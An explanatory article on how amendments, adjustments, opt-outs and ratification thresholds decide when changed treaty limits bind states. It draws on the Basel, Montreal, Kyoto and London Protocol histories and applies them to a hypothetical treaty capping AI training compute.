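# How changes to treaty limits take effect: binding votes, opt-outs and ratification, and the lifting of AI training limits

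## How does a change to a treaty come to bind a state?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Many treaties set limits, such as how many tonnes of an ozone-destroying chemical a country may produce or how much sulphur a ship's fuel may contain. As knowledge and politics change, governments may want a different limit without negotiating a new treaty. They usually vote on the change at a meeting of the parties, which are the states (and in some treaties the European Union) that the treaty binds.

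The effect of that vote depends on the treaty. Under some treaties, the new limit binds every party, including those that voted against it. Under others, it binds every party that does not object in time. Under many, it binds no party until governments ratify it, and some never do. Anyone drafting an international limit on AI training would have to choose among these procedures and think hardest about votes to raise the limit, since developers who want to train larger models will press for them.

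### From a proposal to an obligation

The general rules come from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1969. A change begins as a proposal from one or more parties. Under Article 40, every party must receive notice of the proposal and may take part in deciding what to do about it and in negotiating the text.

Adoption comes next, when the meeting settles the final wording. Treaties commonly require a two-thirds or three-quarters majority for this. Under the ordinary rules, adoption places no new duty on any state, and even a state whose delegate voted for the change can still decline to accept it.

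Each government then decides whether to accept the change. To accept, it sends a formal instrument to the depositary, the body that receives and circulates a treaty's official notices (often the UN Secretary-General). This act may be called ratification, acceptance, approval or accession. The Vienna Convention defines all four as the act by which a state establishes "on the international plane its consent to be bound by a treaty". When two-thirds of the United States Senate vote for a treaty, they give the president permission to ratify it, although news reports often call the vote itself ratification. The country consents on the international plane when the president's instrument goes to the depositary.

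A change has legal effect from the moment it enters into force. Under amendment clauses, this normally happens some weeks or months after a set number of states have accepted the change. If a treaty has no such clause, under Article 24 of the convention the new agreement enters into force only once every state that negotiated it has consented.

The last stage is for the change to take effect in national law. In the United Kingdom, a treaty does not alter domestic law until Parliament legislates, while Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly. This difference would matter for AI because most developers are private companies, which are bound by the law of the country where they operate. In practice, a treaty limit would apply to them through a statute, a licence or an export rule. A government that legislates late must still meet its obligations to the other parties, because Article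 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars states from using national law to justify breaking a treaty.

### The default: no new duty without consent

Article 39 of the Vienna Convention lets parties amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40(4), the amendment does not bind a party that stays out of that agreement. The reasoning is the same as for a contract, in that a state joined on certain terms and the other members cannot change them by outvoting it. As a result, some parties can be bound by the new limit while others keep the old one, and the old limit still governs relations between the two groups. A state that joins after the amendment has entered into force is bound by the amended version unless it declares otherwise.

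Lawyers distinguish amendment, which aims to change a treaty for all the parties, from modification, a side agreement in which some parties change it only among themselves. *Article 39. General rule regarding the amendment of treaties*, a chapter in a commentary on the convention, treats the distinction as clear in theory but difficult to handle in practice. When the treaty does not expressly allow a side agreement, Article 41 permits one only if the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties keep their rights and the treaty's purpose is preserved. States that agreed among themselves to exceed a shared safety limit would struggle to meet those conditions, because the other parties accepted the limit on the understanding that these states would respect it too.

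Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers amendments to multilateral treaties, applies only where the treaty does not provide otherwise. Article 11 lets a state express consent by any means the parties agree on, which can include silence. A state that ratifies a treaty with a special amendment procedure therefore consents in advance to changes made under that procedure. The United States has signed the convention without ratifying it, but the State Department regards many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

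### A cap on AI training, and a vote to raise it

Developers train an AI model by running calculations over text, images and other data and adjusting the model to improve its outputs. They measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic. A training cap is a treaty limit on the FLOP that one run may use. A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month and 10^25 in about nine and a half months.

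An AI halt is an international agreement that stops all training above a training cap. It differs from a company's own pause, which the company can end whenever it likes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. MIRI is a research organisation in California which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. Its *Summary* of the draft lists three thresholds. Inspectors would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and the parties would ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 and all training above 10^24. The last figure is low by current standards. MIRI cites a 2025 estimate that developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, the first of them GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

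No AI halt is in force, and the two governments whose agreement would matter most have so far agreed mainly to talk. In late September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", a new position for him, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Anthropic has delayed pre-training of its next model until at least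 January 2027, as Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposes a halt. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds than cap computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and Lotz describes the proposed limits as evolving ones. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to go further than either company, with a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiation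 of an international slowdown.

Suppose governments conclude a treaty with 60 parties that caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. On 1 January 2030 the parties meet and vote on a proposal to raise the cap to 10^25. All 60 vote, 45 in favour and 15 against. The 45 votes are exactly three-quarters of the total, just enough to pass under the stricter of the two common majorities. The treaty's amendment clause determines whether a laboratory may lawfully begin a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP the next morning.

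### Four ways to depart from the default

The table shows how the default procedure and four alternatives apply to the vote of 1 January 2030. Each procedure has many variants, and the treaties in the fourth column are examples.

| Procedure | What must happen after the vote | Whom the change binds | Example | Result of the 45 to 15 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention default | Governments ratify | Only the parties that ratify | Any treaty without an amendment clause | The cap stays at 10^24 for now, and a party that never ratifies keeps it |
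| Binding adjustment | A fixed delay runs out | Every party, including opponents | Montreal Protocol (ozone-depleting chemicals) | The cap becomes 10^25 for all 60 |
| Tacit acceptance with opt-out | An objection period runs out without enough objections to block the change | Every party that has not opted out | MARPOL (pollution from ships) | If the 15 opponents opt out and do not block the change, the cap becomes 10^25 for the other 45 |
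| Explicit acceptance | A set number of parties declare that they accept | Usually those that accepted, and under some treaties everyone | Basel Convention (hazardous waste) | With a threshold of three-quarters, nothing changes until 45 parties have accepted |
| Expiry on a set date | Nothing: the limit ends unless the parties renew it | Every party | New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | Without a renewal, the cap ends on its date, even if the vote to raise it had failed |

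Explicit acceptance is closest to the default, because a government still has to act before anything changes. Drafters add a threshold so that the amendment can take effect without waiting for every state. The threshold can still be hard to meet. If the example treaty requires acceptance by three-quarters of its parties, all 45 governments that voted yes must also complete their domestic procedures. If even one of their parliaments refuses, the amendment cannot take effect unless one of the 15 opponents accepts it.

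Under tacit acceptance, a government that does nothing is bound by the new figure, whether it agrees, is indifferent or has a backlog in its foreign ministry. One party's objection may exempt that party alone, while objections from a large enough group may stop the change for everybody. Drafters set these two rules separately, so a treaty can have one without the other.

A binding adjustment constrains a state most, because a party that dislikes the outcome can escape it only by leaving the treaty. Unlike the other methods, expiry changes the limit without a vote to change it. Suppose the example cap had a fixed term and renewal took two-thirds of the 60 parties, or 40 votes. Any 21 parties could then end the cap by declining to renew it, even though those 21 alone could not win a vote to raise it.

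### Where the number sits, and which way it moves

One treaty can contain several of these procedures. Drafters usually put the basic duties, institutions and voting rules in the main text. They put lists, quantities and technical specifications in annexes, which some treaties call appendices or schedules, and make these faster to amend. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, a change to the main text needs formal acceptance by governments. But the parties can vote to add a species to the appendices or move it between them, and the change binds every party that does not enter a reservation in time.

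Where the treaty puts the training cap could therefore decide the case of 1 January 2030. If the main text forbids training above 10^24 FLOP and has no special rule for changing that figure, raising it takes an ordinary amendment. If the main text forbids training above "the limit in Annex I" and the annex has a tacit procedure, the new cap could apply within months. This difference comes from drafting practice, not from a general rule of law. Annexes are normally part of the treaty and bind the parties as the main text does, and drafters may attach a fast procedure to any provision. MIRI, for instance, puts its thresholds among the definitions in the main text but would still let a technical body update them, subject to a veto.

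The effect of a change also depends on whether it tightens or loosens a limit, although amendment clauses often cover both in the same words. A party bound by a tighter limit must change its conduct, and may be in breach on the first day if its legislation is late. When a limit is loosened, no party has to use the new permission. Each of the 15 states that voted against 10^25 could keep a ceiling of 10^24 in its own law and comply fully with the treaty without passing new legislation.

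When a treaty limit is loosened, a state that opposed the change loses the right to hold other states to the old one. Before the vote, a state with no large AI developers could protest if a neighbour allowed a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and could call on whatever inspections and penalties the treaty offers. Once the higher cap binds every party, the neighbour's run is lawful, and the opponent cannot stop it by keeping a stricter law at home.

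Delay also affects tightening and loosening differently. While states ratify a tighter limit, the conduct that worried the majority continues. A delay in loosening keeps the old protection in place, but the parties go without whatever benefits the larger models would have brought. Reversing a loosening may also come too late. If the parties raise the cap in 2030 and restore the old one in 2032, the models that laboratories trained in between will still exist.

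## Why can a ratified amendment take decades to enter into force?

A government that ratifies an amendment usually takes on no new duty until enough other governments have done the same. Finland accepted an amendment to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste on 5 September 1996. The amendment took effect for Finland on 5 December 2019, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention on the Control of transboundary Movements*. If the example treaty on AI training required ratification, the 45 governments that voted on 1 January 2030 to raise the cap could face a similar wait.

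### The Basel ban and an unclear sentence

The Basel Convention, in force since 1992, controls shipments of hazardous waste between countries, mainly by requiring the importing country's consent. Many governments also wanted it to stop rich countries from sending such waste to poor ones. The United States and some other developed countries blocked a ban during the original negotiations, according to *Country Status* by the Basel Action Network, a group that campaigns for the ban. In March 1994 the parties agreed to a ban by consensus. Opponents then claimed that a decision of the parties was not legally binding, so on 22 September 1995 the parties adopted the ban again as an amendment. It forbids members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), members of the European Union and Liechtenstein to export hazardous waste to countries outside this group.

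Under Article 17(5) of the Basel Convention, reproduced on the convention's *Amendments* page, an amendment takes effect 90 days after the depositary has received instruments of acceptance from "at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them". Read literally, a single deposit would meet this condition if accepting an amendment means depositing an instrument, because every party that had accepted the amendment would already have deposited one. The drafters presumably meant three-quarters of some larger group, but the sentence does not identify it.

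The number of acceptances needed could be based on the parties at the time of adoption (the "fixed time" approach) or at the time of counting (the "current time" approach). In March 2004 the UN Office of Legal Affairs, which advises the Secretary-General as depositary, favoured current time. In advice published on the Basel Convention website, it said that the Secretary-General always counts current parties when a treaty is silent or ambiguous. The convention then had 159 parties, so the ban needed 120 acceptances, and the figure would have to be recalculated whenever another state joined. The office added in May that neither precedent nor the convention's negotiating records helped.

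The convention had 87 parties in September 1995. Three-quarters of that is 65.25, so the fixed target was 66. The current target rose with the membership, as the table shows. The acceptances come from the deposit dates in the United Nations' *Amendement à la Convention de Bâle sur le contrôle des mouvements transfrontières*, and the membership figure for 2011 from The Maritime Executive's *178 Countries Agree to Allow the Ban on Exports of Toxic Wastes*.

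| Date | Parties to the convention | Three-quarters of them | Acceptances of the ban | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1995 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 66 |
| March 2004 | 159 | 120 | 44 | 76 |
| October 2011 | 178 | 134 | 71 | 63 |
| September 2019 | 187 | 141 | 97 | 44 |
| April 2026 | 191 | 144 | 104 | 40 |

By March 2004, 44 parties to the Basel Convention had accepted the ban. But 72 more parties had joined since its adoption, which raised the number of acceptances needed by 54 on the current count, where the threshold is three-quarters of the parties at the time of counting. The ban was therefore ten acceptances further from entering into force on that count than on the day it was adopted. New parties bring an amendment closer under this rule only if more than three-quarters of them accept it. Only about 30 of the roughly 100 states that joined between 1995 and 2019 had accepted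 the ban by the end of that period, so on the current count it would still not be in force.

Opponents of the ban argued for the current count, according to the Basel Action Network's *Ban Amendment*. The UN's lawyers had reached the same reading from their ordinary practice but did not insist on it. In 2007 they advised that the depositary's practice matters only where the parties have not made their intentions clear, and that the Secretary-General would follow any interpretation the parties formally agreed on.

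After another four years, the parties agreed in October 2011 to a compromise brokered by Indonesia and Switzerland. The text of their decision, BC-10/3, is in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*. It adopts the fixed-time approach, which requires acceptance by three-quarters of the states that were parties when the amendment was adopted. The parties also stated that this reading compels no party to ratify the ban and does not affect other environmental treaties. The decision cut the number of acceptances needed from 134 to 66 without changing the text of Article 17.

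In exchange, only acceptances from countries that were parties in 1995 now counted towards the 66 required. The Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*, a tally kept after the decision, listed 51 such acceptances, so 15 of the 36 remaining governments still had to accept. At their fourteenth meeting, the parties noted that they needed only two more, in a decision reproduced by InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. Saint Kitts and Nevis accepted on 29 August 2019 and Croatia on 6 September. Croatia's acceptance was the 66th that counted, according to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts to prevent* (2019), and the ban entered into force 90 days later, on 5 December. When Croatia's instrument arrived, 97 parties had accepted the ban, but 31 of those acceptances did not count.

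The unclear sentence is the best-known part of this history, but it explains less of the delay than one might expect. Even if the drafters had written the fixed rule into the convention in 1989, the count would not have reached 66 until Croatia ratified. The dispute can only have lengthened the wait if it discouraged governments from ratifying while the number required was uncertain.

### Doha, nuclear material and Kigali

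In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, developed countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. On 8 December 2012, in Doha, the parties adopted an amendment setting a second round of targets for 2013 to 2020. It needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, or 144 according to the UNFCCC, the UN climate body. Five years later, 95 had accepted it, according to *Doha Amendment Reaches 95 Ratifications*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Nigeria deposited the 144th acceptance on 2 October 2020. After a 90-day delay, the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period its targets covered.

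Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) called the result mostly symbolic. By 2018, before the amendment entered into force, the 37 developed countries covered had together cut their emissions by 25.3% from 1990 levels, exceeding their collective goal of 18% by 2020. Governments can begin to follow a tighter limit before it binds them.

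The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with material in international transport. On 8 July 2005 its parties agreed by consensus to extend it to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. The amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and here too the number required rose as more states joined. Jus Cogens (2005), a legal website, gave the number of parties that July as 112, which meant 75 acceptances. By 2016 the convention had 152 parties, so the amendment needed 102, as the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2016), announced. The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, a status list from September 2015, shows 88 acceptances, which would have been enough with 112 parties. Nicaragua supplied the 102nd on 8 April 2016, and the amendment took effect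 a month later.

The Kigali Amendment took effect much faster. On 15 October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that warm the climate. They needed an amendment rather than a binding adjustment because the protocol did not yet control HFCs. The entry-into-force clause, quoted in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017), required only 20 acceptances and set 1 January 2019 as the earliest date. Sweden and Trinidad and Tobago took the total past 20 on 17 November 2017, and the amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019.

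| Amendment | Adopted | Acceptances needed | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel ban | 22 September 1995 | 66 (three-quarters of the parties at adoption) | 5 December 2019 | 24 years |
| Nuclear material | 8 July 2005 | 102 (two-thirds of current parties) | 8 May 2016 | Nearly 11 years |
| Doha | 8 December 2012 | 144 (three-quarters of current parties) | 31 December 2020 | 8 years |
| Kigali | 15 October 2016 | 20 | 1 January 2019 | Just over 2 years |

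### What makes acceptance slow

Much of the difference comes from the number of acceptances required. The Basel ban received its twentieth acceptance, from the Czech Republic, on 28 February 2000. Under Kigali's threshold of 20, it would have entered into force that spring, more than 19 years earlier than it did. The Montreal Protocol has nearly 200 parties, so a three-quarters rule would have required almost 150 acceptances for Kigali. It had 65 by 21 December 2018, according to IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* (2019), so it would have missed its planned date by years.

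Governments were also quicker to accept Kigali, which collected those 65 acceptances in 26 months, while the Basel ban collected eight in the same time. Opposition partly explains this gap. When the ban finally qualified, Japan, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, Russia, India, Brazil and Mexico had stayed out, according to Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019). Nobody had blocked the consensus in 1995, but a government that dislikes an amendment can let it pass at the meeting and then not ratify it. It took only 22 such governments out of 87 to keep the ban from taking effect.

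An amendment can also be held up by states it hardly affects. When the threshold for entry into force is a share of all parties, these states count towards it, and many of them do nothing for years. In the case of the Doha Amendment, Japan, Russia and Canada refused to take part in the second round of targets, but most of the countries that had not ratified by October 2020 were developing countries with no targets to meet. They had little to object to or gain, so a ratification bill could wait behind more urgent business. The Basel ban likewise puts its duty on exporting countries and, as the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* notes, does not expressly set out rights or obligations for importing ones. Yet an importing country's acceptance counted for as much as an exporter's, and the secretariat spent years helping governments with the legal and technical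 work of ratifying.

Some governments wait for others to ratify first. Although the United States had pushed for the negotiations on the nuclear amendment, many countries were waiting for it to ratify before they did, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group. Deadlines and summits can prompt governments to act. Jamaica accepted the Doha amendment and Nigeria followed a day later, as the end of the commitment period approached. Ratification of the nuclear amendment was gradual until the first Nuclear Security Summit, a meeting of heads of government, according to Mondaq's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*.

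A treaty can also penalize countries that stay out. Kigali's parties agreed to restrict trade in HFCs with states that do not join, starting on 1 January 2033 if at least 70 parties had accepted by then. This gives a country that makes or imports refrigeration equipment a commercial reason to ratify before that date, and InforMEA's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)* now lists 173 parties. The penalty is unlikely to explain the first 20 acceptances, which came within 13 months and more than 15 years before any restriction, but it is more likely to have drawn in later and less willing governments. The four amendments cover different subjects, so comparing them cannot cleanly separate these causes, but only the low threshold guarantees an early start, since it works even when most governments are slow.

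Governments can change the Basel Convention's annexes much faster than its main text, because annex changes go through by tacit acceptance, which binds every party that doesn't object in time. In 2019 the parties amended three annexes to control more plastic waste, and the depositary notified governments on 24 September. Only Canada, China and Turkey opted out within the six months allowed for objections, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX to the Convention*, and the changes took effect for the other parties.

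### One treaty, two sets of duties

Even after an amendment enters into force, governments remain divided between those that accepted it and those that did not. The Basel ban now binds 104 of the convention's 191 parties. Japan and Canada, as OECD members, are among the countries the ban targets, but neither has accepted it. Under the convention's older rules, they may still ship hazardous waste to a developing country that consents, while Germany, which accepted the ban, may not. A developing country that wants no such waste must rely on its own import ban, which the convention allows.

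Later acceptances narrow the gap one country at a time. Brazil accepted the ban on 22 March 2023 and became bound by it on 20 June, after its own 90-day delay. Costa Rica accepted on 21 November 2019, two weeks before the general entry into force, but was not bound until February 2020. The nuclear amendment gained parties in the same way, going from 102 acceptances in April 2016 to 136 parties by February 2024, according to an IAEA status list.

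### When the amendment loosens a limit

All four of these amendments added duties, so delay favoured governments that wanted to carry on as before. Under the London Protocol, a treaty against dumping waste at sea, delay instead prolonged a ban. The protocol has allowed countries to store carbon dioxide beneath the seabed since 2006, but Article 6 forbids the export of waste for dumping, which prevented countries without suitable rock from sending their carbon dioxide to a neighbour. In 2009 the parties adopted an amendment to permit such exports. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which is 36 of the 53 members counted by the law firm King & Spalding. Ten years later the amendment was still not in force, according to the IMO, the UN's shipping agency. *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025), from the carbon capture research programme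 IEAGHG, records that the IMO was still encouraging governments to ratify it at the parties' meeting that year.

The ban on exporting carbon dioxide stayed in force for a decade after the parties agreed to relax it. In 2019 the parties adopted a resolution allowing "provisional application", in which states apply a rule before it enters into force. According to the IMO's *Carbon Capture and Sequestration*, two or more countries can now agree to export carbon dioxide if they deposit a declaration and notify the IMO of their arrangements. Countries that want to export do not have to wait for the remaining parties to ratify the amendment.

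In the example treaty, raising the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would need acceptance by 45 of the 60 parties. At a pace like that of the Doha Amendment, the old cap would stay in place until 2038. States without AI developers would have little reason to hurry a bill through parliament, and their delay would hold up the new cap. If the threshold were based on current parties and 20 more states joined, it would rise to 60, so the 45 supporters would need at least 15 more. Under a fixed count, it would stay at 45. Opponents of a higher cap would therefore prefer the current count, while supporters would prefer the fixed one. If the drafters left the point open, the parties could later choose the fixed count by interpretation, as the parties to the Basel Convention did. This would make the cap easier to raise and would not itself require an amendment.

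A low threshold would remove most of this protection. Under a rule like Kigali's, 20 governments could bring the higher cap into force among themselves within about two years, and those 20 would probably include the governments with the largest laboratories. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, they would still be bound by the old cap in relation to every party that had not accepted the change. A training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be permitted among the 20 but would breach their obligations to the other 40. Provisional application could produce the same split sooner, unless it was prohibited under the treaty.

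## How can a vote bind every party without ratification?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987 do not have to wait for ratification when they change the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers. Under Article 2(9), the new limits bind all of them within a year, and no party can opt out.

The protocol limits how much of each chemical a party may produce and consume, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Most limits are percentages of the party's own level in a past year. For CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, that year is 1986. An adjustment can therefore change a limit by altering only a few words. In 1995 the parties lowered the ceiling on developed countries' consumption of HCFCs, the milder chemicals that took over from many CFCs, by replacing "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula. The change appears in the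 Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*.

### The steps of Article 2(9)

Every four years, panels of scientists, engineers and economists assess the state of the ozone layer and the available substitutes. An adjustment must be "based on" the parties' assessments, but the panels have no veto, and the article does not oblige the parties to wait for a recommendation or follow one. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) contains the article's wording and prints the 1987 text beside later changes.

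The secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. This gives governments time to consult their industries, but the parties can still widen a proposal once they meet. In 2018 Russia asked for two more uses of HCFCs during the meeting, and both became part of the adjustment.

At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus, which in treaty practice means that no delegation formally objects. If that fails, they may vote. An adjustment then needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries that vote and a majority of the others that vote. Absences and abstentions do not count.

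The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, then notifies the parties, and the adjustment enters into force six months after the notice unless the decision sets another date. The table gives four examples, with dates from the 1993 handbook, the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) and two United Nations depositary notices, one from 1996 and the other titled *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018).

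| Meeting | Adjustment adopted | In force | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | 7 March 1991 | 8 months |
| Copenhagen | November 1992 | 22 September 1993 | 10 months |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | 5 August 1996 (methyl bromide: 1 January 1997) | 8 months |
| Quito | 9 November 2018 | 21 June 2019 | 7 months |

Each wait is longer than six months because the six months begin with the depositary's notice, which took six weeks to arrive in 2018 and two months to arrive after the Vienna meeting. If the example treaty on AI training copied this procedure, the secretariat would have until 1 July 2029 to circulate the proposal to raise the cap. After the vote on 1 January 2030, the new cap of 10^25 FLOP would take effect for all 60 parties between August and November. A laboratory could not begin a run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP right after the vote, but it could probably do so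 before the end of the year.

### What the London Amendment changed

The 1987 voting rule favoured large consumers. An adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least 50% of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Rich industrial countries consumed most of these chemicals, so a few of them together could block any adjustment. Developing countries could block one only if they cast more than a third of the votes.

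In June 1990 the parties agreed to replace the consumption test with the two separate majorities. The new wording is in the London Amendment, published as the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1990). The amendment also created a fund to cover developing countries' extra compliance costs, so these countries gained money and the power to block later adjustments as a group. Because the voting rule is in the main text, the parties had to change it by amendment rather than by adjustment. The amendment needed ratification and took effect on 10 August 1992.

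The two rules can produce different results from the same vote. Suppose that 20 of the 60 parties in the example treaty have AI developers on their territory and 40 do not. The 45 votes for a higher cap exceed the 40 needed for two-thirds. But if the treaty also required a majority in each group, the result would depend on which states made up the 15 opponents. If 10 of them had AI developers, that group would split 10 to 10 and the cap would not change. If all 15 came from the other group, that group would still favour the change by 25 to 15, and the higher cap would pass. Separate majorities therefore let a group block a change only when at least half of its voting members oppose it.

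### Why a new chemical needs ratification

Article 2(9) applies only to chemicals already in the protocol's annexes. To add a chemical to an annex or remove one, the parties must use Article 2(10), which requires them to follow the amendment procedure of the protocol's parent treaty, the 1985 convention on the ozone layer. Amendments under that procedure need ratification.

The 1987 text was less clear on this point. It referred to the same amendment procedure but added that decisions on new chemicals would "become effective" once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted them. Someone reading only that sentence could conclude that a vote was enough to bring a new chemical under control. The London Amendment deleted that sentence.

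At the London meeting, the parties used an adjustment to tighten the schedules for chemicals already in the protocol, and an amendment to add ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. The adjustment bound every party by March 1991. The amendment took effect 17 months later, and only for the parties that had ratified it.

Once governments have accepted controls on a new chemical, however, the parties can adjust its limits like any others. The London Amendment required consumption of carbon tetrachloride to end in 2000 and that of methyl chloroform in 2005. At Copenhagen in November 1992, just over three months after the amendment entered into force, the parties brought both dates forward to 1996 without needing approval from the parliaments that had approved the London dates.

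The procedures probably differ because a government can judge, when it ratifies, which of its industries the listed chemicals affect, but cannot know which chemicals the parties will want to add later. Although Article 2(9) makes adjustments "binding on all Parties", a party that has not accepted controls on a chemical has no limit for the others to adjust. This no longer matters much for the older chemicals. By 2018 all 197 parties had ratified every amendment except Kigali, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018).

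### Have the parties ever voted on an adjustment?

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, held in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018, but does not record whether the parties voted on any of them. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks, covered the 2018 negotiations daily and mentions no vote on the adjustment. Delegates combined rival proposals in a smaller group, and the full meeting adopted the result without amendment.

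If the parties also adopted the other six by consensus, then no party has yet had to accept a limit that it voted against. The protocol would then be evidence that governments will give up their right to ratify adjustments, but not of how they behave after losing a vote. The voting rule can still influence a negotiation that ends in consensus. A delegation that expects to lose a vote has a reason to drop its objection in exchange for a concession, whereas under strict unanimity it could hold out indefinitely.

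### Can an adjustment loosen a limit?

Article 2(9) allows "adjustments and reductions" of production or consumption. If every adjustment had to be a reduction, the word "adjustments" would add nothing, so the phrase seems to cover increases as well.

The original treaty, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), contains evidence against this reading. The 1987 text required developed countries to cut CFC consumption to 50% of the 1986 level, but allowed the parties to cancel this step by a special vote. Cancellation required two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of total consumption, whereas the consumption threshold for an ordinary adjustment was only 50%. The drafters apparently wanted dropping a planned reduction to be harder than deepening one, and they would have had little reason to write the stricter test if an ordinary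 adjustment could also have cancelled the cut.

The parties replaced the reduction with deeper ones and never dropped it. After Copenhagen, the limit on CFCs for developed countries was zero from 1996. The parties removed the cancellation clause along with the old schedule, so Article 2(9) requires the same majority to tighten a limit as to loosen it.

The 2018 meeting in Quito then used that procedure to relax a rule. From 1 January 2020, developed countries had to end their consumption of HCFCs, except for an allowance of 0.5% of their baseline each year until 2030. They could use this allowance only to service refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment that already existed. The protocol's technical panel had reported that some other needs would continue after 2020, and the United States, Australia and Canada proposed changes. The result is in the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed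 by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*, which adds three permitted uses:

- servicing fire-fighting and fire-protection equipment that existed on 1 January 2020
- solvents for making rocket engines
- medical sprays for treating burns

The same uses apply to developing countries, with 2030 in place of 2020. The 0.5% figure did not change, so a developed country has a wider choice of uses but may consume no more HCFCs under the allowance than before.

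The adjustment also lets the parties permit whatever production or consumption they consider necessary for uses they agree are essential. This exemption has no percentage limit, so it could allow more than the 0.5%. The parties had added similar exemptions to the final phase-out of CFCs and other chemicals in the 1990s, sometimes together with an earlier deadline. For example, the London Amendment set the limit for carbon tetrachloride at zero from 2000, with no exemption for essential uses, and the later text moved the date to 1996 and added an exemption.

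Nigeria warned in Quito that the exemptions could lead to a flood of requests from other parties. When several developing countries sought more time for air conditioning in very hot climates, other countries called this a "blank check", and the meeting agreed only to examine the question. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports these policy objections but no objection to the parties' power to loosen the rule by adjustment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* expressly bases the change on Article 2(9).

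The parties' practice therefore supports the broader reading of "adjustments". But the precedent is modest, because delegates agreed on the text, the permitted uses were narrow, and the change took effect six months before the 2020 limit began to apply. The parties have not tested whether a majority could raise a major limit over the objections of a large minority.

### Exemptions that leave the limit in place

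The parties have relied on a different method for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. The limit has been zero for developed countries since 2005 and for developing countries since 2015, but the parties can allow production or consumption for uses they agree are critical. They do this by an ordinary decision under a clause already in the protocol. Because the decision does not amend or adjust the text, the six-month periods in Article 2(9) do not apply.

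In Quito, the technical committee on methyl bromide discussed requests from Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, Mexico and South Africa. The parties then granted exemptions to four of these countries. For 2019, Argentina could use the gas on strawberries and tomatoes, Canada on strawberry runners (young plants for replanting), and South Africa in mills and houses. Australia could use it on strawberry runners in 2020. The parties set a permitted quantity for each country and left open the possibility of approving more later.

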